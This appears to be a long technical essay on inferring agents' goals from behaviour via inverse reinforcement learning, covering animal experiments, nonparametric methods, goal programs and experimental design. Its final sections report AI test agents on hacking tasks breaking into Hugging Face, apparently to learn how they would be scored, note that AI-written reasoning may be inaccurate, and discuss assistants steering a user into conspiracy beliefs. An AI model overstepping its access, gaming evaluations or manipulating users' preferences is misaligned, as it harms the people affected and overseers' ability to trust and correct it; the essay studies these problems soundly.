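Suppose the pump that feeds the water port also warms it, and that a mouse values a warm place at 2 and a drink at 1. The observer describes places only by water and darkness, and hasn't thought of warmth. On each trip the mouse chooses between the port and a bare dead end equally far away. The port is worth 3 more than the dead end, so with $\lambda = 1$ the mouse chooses the port 95% of the time. The observer concludes that a drink is worth 3.

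The mistake does no harm in this maze because the inferred reward predicts new trips exactly as well as the true one. Held-out likelihood therefore can't reveal it. Then the experimenters move the pump so that it warms the bare dead end instead of the water. The observer still expects the mouse to choose the water 95% of the time, but the mouse chooses it only 27% of the time.

To see what happened in general, let $\phi_k$ be the observer's features, $\theta_k$ their true weights, and $\psi$ a missing feature with weight $\eta$. In any one environment, $\psi$ equals some mixture of the known features plus a remainder, $\psi = \sum_k c_k \phi_k + u$. The true reward is therefore

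$$r(s) = \sum_k (\theta_k + \eta c_k)\,\phi_k(s) + \eta\, u(s).$$

The known features absorb all of the missing feature's effect except the remainder, $u$. In the maze, warmth and water always occur together, so $u$ is zero and the weight on water rises from 1 to 3. If the maze also had a cold port, the mouse would prefer the warm one, and no weight on water could explain why.

To notice that misfit, the observer would have to check predictions against behaviour, not just compare candidate rewards with one another. Suppose one candidate predicts that a mouse turns left 80% of the time and another predicts 20%, and the mouse turns left on 60 of 100 trips. The evidence favours the first candidate by $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one. Yet 60 left turns is five standard deviations below the 80 that candidate predicted.

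An observer could avoid choosing features by giving every place its own reward, as goal maps do. A map could fit a preference for one port over another, but it wouldn't show that warmth explained the preference, and it would be out of date as soon as the pump moved. The "explore" map of the labyrinth may have the same weakness, if novelty attracted the mice rather than those particular places.

A feature can also be on the observer's list but missing from the environment. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) simulated agents on a grid of coloured objects. One agent liked blue and disliked red, but the random layout contained no blue objects, so its behaviour showed only that it avoided red. Like the dormant coin reward in Bailey's simulation, its taste for blue would affect its behaviour only once blue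 objects appeared.

### Letting the number of rewards grow

If an agent might acquire new goals, the observer could start by not fixing their number in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, sort trajectories into groups that share a reward, and let the data open new groups. Their prior, a Dirichlet process, handles trajectories as if they arrived one at a time. If $M$ trajectories have arrived and $n_k$ of them are in group $k$, the next one has prior probabilities

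$$P(\text{group } k) = \frac{n_k}{M+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new group}) = \frac{\alpha}{M+\alpha}.$$

$\alpha$ controls how likely new groups are to form. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of groups under the prior is about three for 10 trajectories, five for 100 and between seven and eight for 1,000, so it keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

The observer then updates these probabilities using the agent's behaviour. If nine trips are already in a "water" group, the tenth has a 10% prior chance of needing a new reward. If that trip is 30 times as probable under the new reward as under the water reward, the chance rises to 77%. In practice, a sampling algorithm repeatedly reassigns trajectories among groups and adjusts each group's reward, and the observer counts how often each grouping occurs.

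Choi and Kim tested the method on three simulated drivers with different styles, using three short recordings of each. It found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior for the weights. A driver who followed the inferred rewards would have lost about 0.35 units of value, compared with 0.52 if the observer had analysed each recording separately. With an older method that needs a maximum number of groups, the loss was 0.89 when the maximum was six and 4.53 when it was three, the true number, because the method often got stuck on a poor grouping.

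The method also sorted 12 recordings of four people playing *Mario Bros* into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's, and split the games of a player who hunted enemies between two groups.

However, each new reward only reweights the same features. For *Mario Bros*, Choi and Kim supplied eight features, including collecting a coin, killing an enemy and moving right. If a player had been trying to jump on every block, the method might have opened a new group for those games, but it would have described the goal as a mixture of coins, enemies and walls. Choi and Kim point out that one could use a separate feature for every state and action. That would allow any reward over the recorded states, but it would bring back all the ambiguity of potential shaping, and it still couldn't represent warmth if nobody had recorded the temperature.

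Other methods can represent more goals but still have this limit. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build new features by joining predefined ones with a logical "and", so their method could discover that a mouse likes places that are both dark and wet. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines, which keep track of what has already happened and so can represent drinking and then going home as a single goal.

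Recent work mostly improves the grouping. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) train a neural network to group trajectories with similar movements, then infer a reward for each group. Their method doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It grouped trajectories and learned rewards better than an established method that does need the number, which they ran with 3, 6 and 12 groups. It can also take in new kinds of behaviour without full retraining. But a mouse that runs to the port for water and one that runs there for warmth move in the same way, so the method would probably put them in one group.

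Katupilla and Lakshminath returned to Choi and Kim's model and separated the trajectories of two types of agent perfectly. But the method settled on two types only in runs of 500 rounds of sampling. After 300 rounds, it found three or four at every setting of $\alpha$ they tried. The average error in the inferred weights was 1.36, on a measure where 0 means that the weights point in the right direction and 1.41 means that they are at right angles to it. This suggests that the weights were inaccurate, although Katupilla and Lakshminath describe them as accurate.

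Both methods, like Choi and Kim's, assume the goal stays the same within a trajectory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* lets the goal change, but only among a fixed number of rewards. None of these methods can add a feature the observer has not recorded.

### Coming up with goals while watching

People seem to infer goals without a complete list of possibilities. When a friend gets up and walks to the kitchen, a few likely goals come to mind, and what the friend does next rules some of them out. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) turn this process into an algorithm and test it on a game called Block Words. The player watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses which three- to eight-letter English word they are spelling. The blocks on the table could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario.

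After each move, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It looks at the partial word on the table and proposes a few completions, using statistics on which letters tend to follow which. This takes almost no computation.
2. For each proposed word $g$, it simulates how a reasonable but imperfect planner would have stacked the blocks. It then gives the word the weight
$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,\prod_t P(a_t \mid g)}{Q(g)},$$
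where $P(g)$ is how common the word is, $P(a_t|g)$ is the probability of each move so far, and $Q(g)$ is the probability that step 1 would propose the word.
3. It multiplies the weights of words kept from earlier by the probability of the latest move.
4. It draws a small number of words, $N$, in proportion to their weights and forgets the rest.

Dividing by $Q(g)$ prevents a word from seeming likely just because it comes to mind easily. Step 3 removes guesses that have stopped making sense. If someone puts an *i* on top of *nk*, "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put a *t* on top of the *p*, they would have to take the *t* off to spell "pink", so the weight of that guess falls sharply. An algorithm that only completed words would keep proposing "pink".

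Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 16 scenarios to 100 people, 50 per scenario. In some scenarios the obvious completion was irrational given the moves, and in others the first few moves were misleading. The researchers dropped 175 of the 800 sets of responses because participants had not revised their guesses as instructed. The table compares people's guesses with each method's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

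| Source of guesses | Similarity to people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Other participants | 0.44 |
| Proposals with filtering | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |

The filtered method resembled people most closely when it kept only two words at a time, though the differences are small. This suggests that a good source of proposals can replace a long list. The method was better at modeling people than at identifying the correct word, to which it gave an average probability of only 15–18%.

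The words also came from a dictionary, and the participants knew the answer was an English word. If someone had been spelling a surname, or building the tallest tower they could, the algorithm would still have settled on some English word. It also assumes that each scenario has a single goal, so new evidence can change its guess about what that goal is, but it can't infer that the goal itself has changed.

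### Goals written as programs

A programming language supplies parts from which an observer can build an unlimited number of goals, instead of choosing from a dictionary of finished ones. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual child's bedroom full of toys, and translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs. One program might award a point each time the player holds a ball, the ball then flies through the air, and it lands in the bin. Running the program on a recording of someone's actions gives a score, so the program is a reward function that depends on history.

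Of the 126 distinct structures in the games' programs, the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. An observer who had seen many games would therefore recognise most of the structures in a new one, but would probably also find something unfamiliar.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. They trained a scoring function with 89 features to tell human games from randomly corrupted ones. They then used an evolutionary search to find high-scoring games that differed from one another. Half of the 2,000 resulting games scored higher than the median human game.

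A hundred people then rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. When a generated game was of the same broad type as some human game, the ratings showed no significant difference. When no participant had invented a game of that type, people rated it about 1.4 points less human-like on a five-point scale and about one point less understandable. This is discouraging because an observer most needs good proposals for goals unlike any seen before.

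The study generates goals rather than inferring them from behaviour, though Davidson and colleagues suggest that future work could use their programs as a prior for such inference. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have since inferred reward programs from behaviour using a different method. A language model writes candidate programs, and an evolutionary search improves them until they explain an expert's trajectories. The method learned accurate rewards for simulated robots, agents following simple instructions and tasks in phone apps. People can read the resulting code, which makes it easier to spot a goal that makes no sense.

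These were benchmark tasks, so someone had already written down the expert's goal. A language model has been trained on text about a vast range of human goals and might well suggest warmth as a goal to someone studying a mouse. It may be less useful for a goal nobody has described, which GRACE's tests don't cover. The code can also refer only to what the observer has measured. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward program can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if the available variables omit something important.

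Sigaud and colleagues distinguish two kinds of open-ended problem. In a first-order problem, new goals keep appearing but all come from one space, as when an agent tries to run faster and faster. In a second-order problem, new spaces of goals keep appearing too. The new weights, words and programs in the methods above are all first-order novelties. When an agent starts to care about something that the observer's features, dictionary or programming language cannot express, someone has to extend it by hand.

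### Testing for general motives

An observer could also look for a general motive behind the behaviour, such as curiosity, instead of trying to name particular goals. Researchers have proposed several such motives, and three are common enough to have standard definitions.

Novelty-seeking means visiting many different states. One measure is the entropy of the states visited,

$$H = -\sum_s p(s) \log p(s),$$

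where $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. A mouse that divides its time equally among four corridors scores 2 bits, and one that never leaves its nest scores 0.

Information gain is the fall in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. The first press of a lever may teach an agent a lot, and the hundredth almost nothing. Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over what happens next. In state $s$ it is

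$$\max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s),$$

the most information that the choice of action $A$ could carry about the next state $S'$. At a junction where four actions lead reliably to four places, empowerment is 2 bits. In a cage where every action leaves the mouse where it was, it is 0.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, calculated all three from recordings of agents playing three Atari games and Minecraft, over two billion time steps in total. For empowerment, they measured the control agents actually exercised, not the maximum possible. Some agents were trained on the game's score and some to explore, while one acted at random and one did nothing. Matusch and colleagues then compared each measure with the game's score and with how much the agent's screens overlapped with those human players saw.

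| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the screens seen | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The correlations with human similarity are weaker evidence that people play out of curiosity than they appear, because the agent that does nothing scores at or near the bottom on every measure, which pushes all the correlations up. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the correlation between entropy and human similarity, calculated from the published values, is about 0.83 across all seven agents and about 0.05 without that one. In *Breakout* it stays near 0.80, so the problem does not affect every game equally.

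A more basic objection is that an agent can score highly on a motive it does not have. The random agent had the highest entropy and information gain in Minecraft, and the highest empowerment in *Breakout*, where almost any action moves the paddle. In *Seaquest*, an agent trained only on the game's score had the highest empowerment, because most of the actions that matter there earn points.

Conversely, an agent can have a motive and still score low on the observer's measure of it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI agents in Crafter, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft. An early version of the study appeared in *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du and Kosoy, 2023). One agent was trained to maximise entropy, yet it had lower entropy than the other trained agents. It pursued entropy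 in its own internal description of the game, while the researchers measured it in theirs. The observer's choice of how to describe states therefore matters as much here as it does for specific goals.

In the study, 26 children and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes without being told what to aim for. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making tools. Information gain was not related to how many they unlocked, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying many actions that have no effect.

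These correlations don't show that the players wanted variety or control. Lidayan and colleagues define a state partly by what the player is carrying. Someone who wants only a stone pickaxe has to gather wood and stone and build a table, and each step creates new states and new things the player can do, so entropy and empowerment would both rise as a by-product. Skill could also raise achievements, entropy and empowerment together, whatever the player wanted.

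A stronger test would treat each motive as a candidate reward, work out the policy it implies, and check whether that policy predicts individual choices better than specific goals do. Neither study does this. The most informative choices would be those where the motives imply different actions. For instance, a screen of random noise is always new but can't be controlled, so it should attract an agent that seeks entropy but not one that seeks empowerment.

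Even if a motive passed such a test, an observer still wouldn't know what the agent was trying to do at a given moment. With people, the observer can sometimes find out by listening. Lidayan and colleagues transcribed what the players said to themselves and found that about 21% of the children's remarks expressed a goal, compared with 10% of the adults'. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who voiced goals more often also unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). One player said, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". An observer with only the recorded moves would probably have attributed the death that followed to bad play.

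## Can experiments settle what observation leaves open?

An observer who can't ask an agent what it wants can still change the agent's surroundings and see what it does next. If the reward stays the same, one well-chosen change can be enough to identify it.

### Two conditions, one reward

Behaviour in a single environment determines the reward only up to one free number per state. Cao and colleagues prove that a second policy can remove this freedom if the reward stays the same but the discount factor differs or the transition probabilities differ sufficiently.

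The two rooms show why. The agent heads for the water with probability 0.8 from either room, and its log-odds of doing so have two parts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{water})}{P(\text{nest})} = a + \gamma d.$$

Here $a$ is the extra immediate reward for heading to the water, and $d$ is how much more valuable it is to be in the water room than in the nest. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the observer learns only that $a + 0.9d = 1.39$. Of the two opposite-looking rewards that fit this behaviour, the first has $a = 1.39$ and $d = 0$, and the second has $a = -7.61$ and $d = 10$.

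Suppose the same agent becomes less patient, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Because the agent behaves the same way in both rooms, $d$ doesn't depend on $\gamma$. Under the first reward, it would still head for the water 80% of the time. Under the second, its log-odds would be $-7.61 + 5 = -2.61$, so it would head for the water only 7% of the time. Observing the agent at both values of $\gamma$ gives the observer two equations for two unknowns.

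An experimenter can't set a mouse's patience directly, but could end its trips at random. A 44% chance of ending at each step would lower the mouse's effective discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.5, as long as the mouse understood the risk and nothing it valued came afterwards. Rebuilding the exit to lead back into the water room would also work, because the mouse's choice there would then reveal the immediate rewards.

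In a larger environment, the observer writes the reward once for each condition and sets the two expressions equal. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the agent's value functions in the two conditions, then for every state and action

$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \lambda \log \pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ are averages over the states $s'$ that the action can lead to in each condition. Only $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unknown, and the equations are linear. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data. With $n$ states there are $2n$ unknowns, and one always stays free because adding a constant to the reward changes nothing. The observer can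 therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $2n - 1$, which means that it contains that many independent equations.

If only the discount factor changes, the test is simpler. Subtract the transition matrix of each other action from that of the first action, stack the results, and check that the rank is $n - 1$. In the two rooms, this gives

$$T_{\text{stay}} - T_{\text{move}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

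The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the rank is 1, as the test requires. If someone locked the door, both actions would leave the agent where it was, so the difference would be all zeros and changing the agent's patience would reveal nothing.

The test also fails if part of the state changes independently of what the agent does. Suppose a lamp in the maze goes on and off by itself. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is then enough to identify the full reward, because the mouse has no reason to act differently whether it loves or hates the light. This gap matters only once the mouse can control the lamp.

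An observer can often predict behaviour without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where wind pushed them about. Observing four agents, each in a different pattern of wind, was enough to predict optimal behaviour in other patterns, although part of the reward stayed unknown. In general, observations from one set of environments are enough to predict behaviour in a new one if watching an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

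These results assume that the policies are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two conditions are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Suppose the agent has the second reward, with $d = 10$, and the observer records 10,000 choices in each condition. The typical error in $d$ is about 0.12 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but about 3.5 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

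### Letting the observer choose

If the observer can design the environments, a strict optimiser also becomes informative. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that never makes mistakes and has a reward that depends only on the state. They first set aside differences that could never affect behaviour, such as measuring rewards in dollars or cents. An observer who can rearrange the world at will can then remove the rest of the ambiguity as follows:

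1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its state or swap to the other one in the pair. Keep the state it prefers from each pair and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$.
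3. If the agent takes the gamble, raise $\alpha$. If it stays, lower $\alpha$. Halve the range of possible values each time.

If the agent is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, the value of its current state lies 70% of the way from that of the worst state to that of the best. The observer can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. For the mouse's 127 places, 14 experiments would find the best and worst, and ten more would estimate the value of each remaining place to within a thousandth of the range.

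An experimenter can easily move walls in a maze, but can't send a mouse from a dead end to a random place they choose. An agent that always goes to place $x$ might also like place $y$ a little. Suppose the experimenter builds walls that put $x$ 11 steps away and $y$ 4 steps away, and the agent then goes to $y$. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no other rewards on the way, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or about a fifth, as much as $x$.

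Amin and Singh's second algorithm chooses each new maze so that the agent's behaviour will rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it can, even in the worst case. It needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When they tried 100 mazes one at a time, with many settings of the method, the largest error in a square's inferred reward was always more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes worked much better.

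An observer can also add rewards instead of changing the walls. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into a hidden part that is the same in every task and a known part specific to each task. For a driver who is parking, the known part might be getting into the space, and the hidden part might include not boxing in the neighbours. If the observer can set the known part freely, it can find the hidden part by halving, much as above. For example, if the driver gives up a bonus of 2, but not 3, to avoid boxing someone in, avoiding it is worth between 2 and 3 to the driver.

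This requires the bonus to be in the same units as the hidden reward, which is easy to arrange in a simulation. An experimenter could give a mouse extra sugar, but how much the mouse values sugar is part of what the experimenter is trying to find out.

Amin and colleagues also consider an observer that can't choose the tasks. The observer is a program that proposes how to do each task, and the person corrects it with a demonstration only if the proposal is bad enough. The program keeps a region of possible hidden rewards and acts on the one at the centre. Each correction cuts the region through its centre, which limits the number of corrections to roughly a multiple of the square of the number of states. However, a program that no longer needs correcting may still not have identified the reward, because if it faces the same task every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration.

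Other methods choose where to explore within one environment. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies an observer who doesn't know how the environment works and can ask an expert what to do only in the states the observer reaches. In the paper's example, the expert recommends the path to a carrot although there is treasure elsewhere. The expert may prefer the treasure but know that the path to it is nearly impassable, so the observer has to explore the paths to interpret the advice.

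Their algorithm explores where doing so should most reduce the uncertainty that matters for choosing a good policy. In a test with four paths, it needed about 10,800 samples to find a reasonably good policy, compared with 17,800 for random exploration and 24,200 for a simpler version that explored wherever uncertainty was greatest. Even with unlimited samples, it can't narrow the rewards beyond the set that fits the expert's advice in that environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead has the observer choose a sequence of environments for the expert, which can narrow that set.

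### Fed worms and starved worms

In experiments on motivation, researchers often change the animal and leave the environment as it is. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, raised the worm *C. elegans* at 20°C, with or without food. They then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a food-free plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour.

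Their model starts from what a worm would do if it wanted nothing, which is to keep going in roughly the same direction. Wanting something makes the worm more likely to move to valuable states:

$$\pi(s'|s) \propto P(s'|s)\, e^{v(s')},$$

where $P$ describes the aimless movement and $v$ is the value of a state. A state consists of the temperature and how fast it is changing for the worm. Because the model specifies both the aimless movement and the cost of departing from it, the observed movements determine $v$ up to a constant, and the reward follows from $v$. The model thus gets from an assumption what Cao and colleagues get from a second condition.

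Fed worms valued being at 20°C. They favoured warming up when they were colder than that and cooling down when they were hotter. Starved worms valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it, and their escape from it didn't depend on how fast the temperature was changing. Destroying a pair of heat-sensing neurons called AFD also removed the fed worms' response to changes in temperature, and those worms moved toward the cold.

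These results show that a worm's feeding history changes what it seeks on the plate, but not that any worm's goal changed, because the fed and starved worms were separate groups. The two groups may have had the same reward. Fed worms had learned that 20°C meant food and starved worms that it meant no food, so both could have been looking for food with different beliefs about where to find it. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the fed worms' directed movement comes from learning this association. An experiment could separate the explanations by raising all the worms with food at 20°C and then making half of them hungry somewhere else before the test.

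### Devaluation

Psychologists can test more directly what an animal is working for by making one outcome less valuable and seeing whether the animal still works for it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test, the researchers let them drink that flavour freely for 45 minutes, and before another they gave them a different flavour. Mice with only limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing.

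The other flavour controls for the possibility that the mice were just full. *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* describes a version without this control and acknowledges that general fullness might explain its results. Another solution is to give rats two levers that earn different foods. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had filled up on one food pressed its lever less than the other one, whether or not they had received cocaine.

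The levers deliver nothing during these tests. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* explains that the animal then has to rely on what it remembers about each action and on how much it now values the outcome. If the lever still delivered food, the animal could press it, find the food unappealing and stop, without having had the food in mind when it first pressed. The tests last only five or ten minutes, partly so that the animal doesn't learn that pressing no longer delivers food.

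Devaluation can expose a goal that the observer has overlooked. Suppose the mouse values the warmth of the port at 2 and a drink at 1, but the observer hasn't thought of warmth and believes that a drink is worth 3. If the mouse drinks its fill before the trip, the observer expects it to choose the port half the time. The mouse will choose the port 88% of the time, because the port is still warm.

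The result is harder to interpret when the animal keeps working. The mouse at the warm port does so because it is pursuing something that the experimenter didn't devalue, not out of habit. Yet psychologists usually take continued work as the sign of a habit, an action that the animal performs without regard to its consequences.

### When the experiment changes the goal

Devaluation changes a reward on purpose, whereas identifying a reward from several environments requires it to stay the same. Amin and colleagues explicitly assume that the hidden part of the reward is the same in every task. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent adapt as its environment varies, explicitly provided its reward is fixed. For an agent that revises its goals, the new environment may itself produce a new reward, as it did when Bailey turned coins into vitamins.

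If the observer wrongly assumes that the reward is fixed, two conditions can be worse than one. Suppose the agent in the two rooms wants water at first, with $a = 1.39$ and $d = 0$. By the time the experimenter has lowered its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5, the agent wants the nest as much as it had wanted the water, so it heads for the water only 20% of the time. The observer solves the two equations and gets $a = -4.85$ and $d = 6.93$. These values fit both sessions perfectly, but they describe an agent that dislikes going to the water and greatly values being there, which was not true in either session.

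Sometimes the data would reveal the mistake. In the two rooms, a fixed reward requires the difference between the two rooms' log-odds to be the same in both conditions. The change from water to nest passed this check because it affected both rooms equally. A larger environment provides many more checks. With four actions at each of its 127 places, the maze gives 508 equations. Fitting the unknowns under a fixed reward can use up only 253 of them. If the test of Rolland and colleagues is satisfied, the other 255 must hold without any further fitting. A change of goal would be unlikely to satisfy them all by chance, although small violations could go unnoticed in noisy data.

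#### Short probes

One solution is to finish the experiment before the goal changes much. Suppose the agent makes ten choices a minute, and its log-odds of heading for the water drift by 0.01 a minute for reasons unrelated to the experiment. The observer watches the agent under a discount factor of 0.9, then under 0.5 for the same length of time. The table gives the approximate error in $d$ from each source.

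| Length of each session | Error from too few choices | Error from drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 23 minutes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 minutes | 0.3 | 2.5 |

More data makes the estimate worse once sessions last longer than about 20 minutes. An observer who doesn't know how fast the goal drifts can't tell where this point is, but can reduce the problem by running the conditions in the order 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9. A steady drift then affects both conditions equally and cancels out. Devaluation studies similarly guard against order effects by testing half the animals in each order.

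Neither precaution helps if the new condition changes the goal immediately. If the agent wants water whenever its discount factor is 0.9 and the nest whenever it is 0.5, every short session will show the same misleading pattern. A probe therefore has to be short relative to both the time the agent's goals take to respond to it and the time they take to drift.

#### A stable rule

The alternative is to let the reward change and assume that the reward-update rule doesn't. If $x_t$ is what happens to the agent at time $t$, the observer assumes that

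$$r_{t+1} = U(r_t, x_t),$$

where $U$ is always the same rule. Different environments then give the agent different histories, and the observer looks for one rule and one starting reward that explain its behaviour in all of them.

Thirst is the easiest case because, in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward function is fixed once the state includes the animal's needs. The methods for fixed rewards then apply to the environment with this expanded state, if the observer can measure or estimate the needs and the animal foresees how they will change.

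Bailey's creatures would be harder to study because the observer would have to track each one's inherited expectations as well as its reward coefficients, and learning lags behind both. Still, someone could vary the coin supply in several populations, fit a rule to most of them and predict how the rest would come to behave. A successful prediction would be good evidence for the rule. If the rule itself evolves, the observer would have the same problem inferring rules that they had inferring rewards.

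### Which reward should a helper serve?

Some observers want to help the agent they are watching, and helping someone can change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI assistants and the people who use them. They extend the Markov decision process to a dynamic reward MDP, which consists of

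$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ is the set of actions the assistant can take. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible state of mind of the person, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function they would use to judge events in that state of mind. The transition function $T(s', \theta' | s, \theta, a)$ gives the chance that an action leads to a new state of the world and a new state of mind.

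Carroll and colleagues use the model to define influence exactly. They compare how the person's reward develops under the assistant's policy with how it would develop if the assistant always did nothing. If the probabilities of reward histories differ between the two cases, the assistant has influenced the reward. An experimenter could use the same definition to judge whether a probe had disturbed an animal's goals. This would require a comparable group of animals that nobody probes.

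In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state of mind, Bob gives this a reward of −100 and wants the assistant never to do it, even if he became a believer. Once he believes the theories, he gives it +100 and wants the assistant always to do it, even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to every reward function that Bob could come to have.

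The assistant knows both of Bob's reward functions and exactly what switches him from one to the other. Yet what it should do depends on whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Turns him into a believer if they will interact for more than two steps |
| Bob's at the end | Turns him into a believer even if there is only one step |
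| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, and keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with doing nothing | Does nothing |

Over three steps, for example, Bob would give rewards of −100, 100 and 100 at the time, so making him a believer scores higher.

Judging by the person's initial reward can go wrong, though it seems the safest choice because the assistant gains nothing from making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. An assistant that serves his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 units of reward per step by his own later judgement.

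The last row of the table is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. It allows influence only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. This rules out harm by any of the person's own standards, but often forbids the assistant from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

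Adding $\theta$ to the state lets the assistant forecast what Bob will want after each action, just as adding thirst helped to predict the mouse. But Bob's two reward functions still disagree about the same events, and the mathematics gives no way to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could also describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. If the assistant were introducing a reluctant pupil to music that the pupil would come to love, many people would want it to go ahead.

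Asking which changes of mind the person would welcome might not settle the matter, because Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer might disagree about that too. Carroll and colleagues' model can express such preferences only indirectly, and they suggest letting reward functions assign value to changes from one reward function to another. An observer would then have to infer those values as well.

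## Can the goals of AI agents be inferred from what they do?

The agent being observed may be an AI system, such as a language model that writes software or looks for security flaws. In some ways it is easier to study than a mouse. Its developer knows the reward it was trained on, can start many copies of it from the same point, and can read what it writes while it decides what to do. But the agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on, and the reasoning it writes may not be accurate.

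In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the tasks. Outside investigators then read the agents' messages and reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them.

### Recovering a reward from a language model

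A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule adds that token to the text. Developers first train the model to imitate human writing and then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning. A common method gives the model a reward $R(x,y)$ for answering prompt $x$ with text $y$, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective is

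$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as the model of worms on a warm plate, with the original model in place of aimless movement. Taking logarithms gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is a free number for each prompt. Suppose training makes a model four times as likely to refuse a request politely and half as likely to reply with an insult. The reward for the refusal must then be higher by $\beta \log 8$, or about $2.08\beta$. An observer who has both models can calculate this without watching either of them act, but can't compare answers to different prompts.

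The formula assumes that training reached the best possible policy, which it rarely does. The observer therefore recovers a reward that would make the finished model optimal. This reward may differ from the one the developer used, and the observer often wants to know how.

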